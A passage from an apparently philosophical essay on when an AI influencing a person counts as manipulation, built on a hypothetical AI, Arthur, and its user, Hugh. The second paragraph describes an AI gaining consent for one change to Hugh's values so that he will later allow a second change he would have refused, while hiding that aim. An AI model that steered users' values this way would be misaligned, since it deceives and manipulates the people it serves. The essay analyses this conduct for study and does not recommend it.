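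Excluding only unauthorised aims fits Christiano's reply to Armstrong that he would not want an AI to choose actions in order to change his values without his knowledge. It also explains why the same lesson can be help for one person and manipulation for another. Arthur doesn't need a complete theory of human values, because he needs to know only which changes Hugh has agreed to. He still has to interpret Hugh's requests, and much can depend on the interpretation, as with "help me live longer".

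Hugh could end up badly off even with a perfect interpreter. Side effects would remain, so articles that Arthur chose purely for Hugh's enjoyment could still move him ten positions from where he began. One permitted change could also make Hugh more willing to permit another. On Monday, Arthur might ask whether Hugh would like to become more open to advice, and Hugh might agree. On Tuesday, Arthur might ask to reshape his ambitions, and Hugh might now allow what he would have refused before the first change. He would have authorised each change before it happened. Arthur would have acted without his permission only if it sought the first change in order to get the second and didn't tell him so on Monday.
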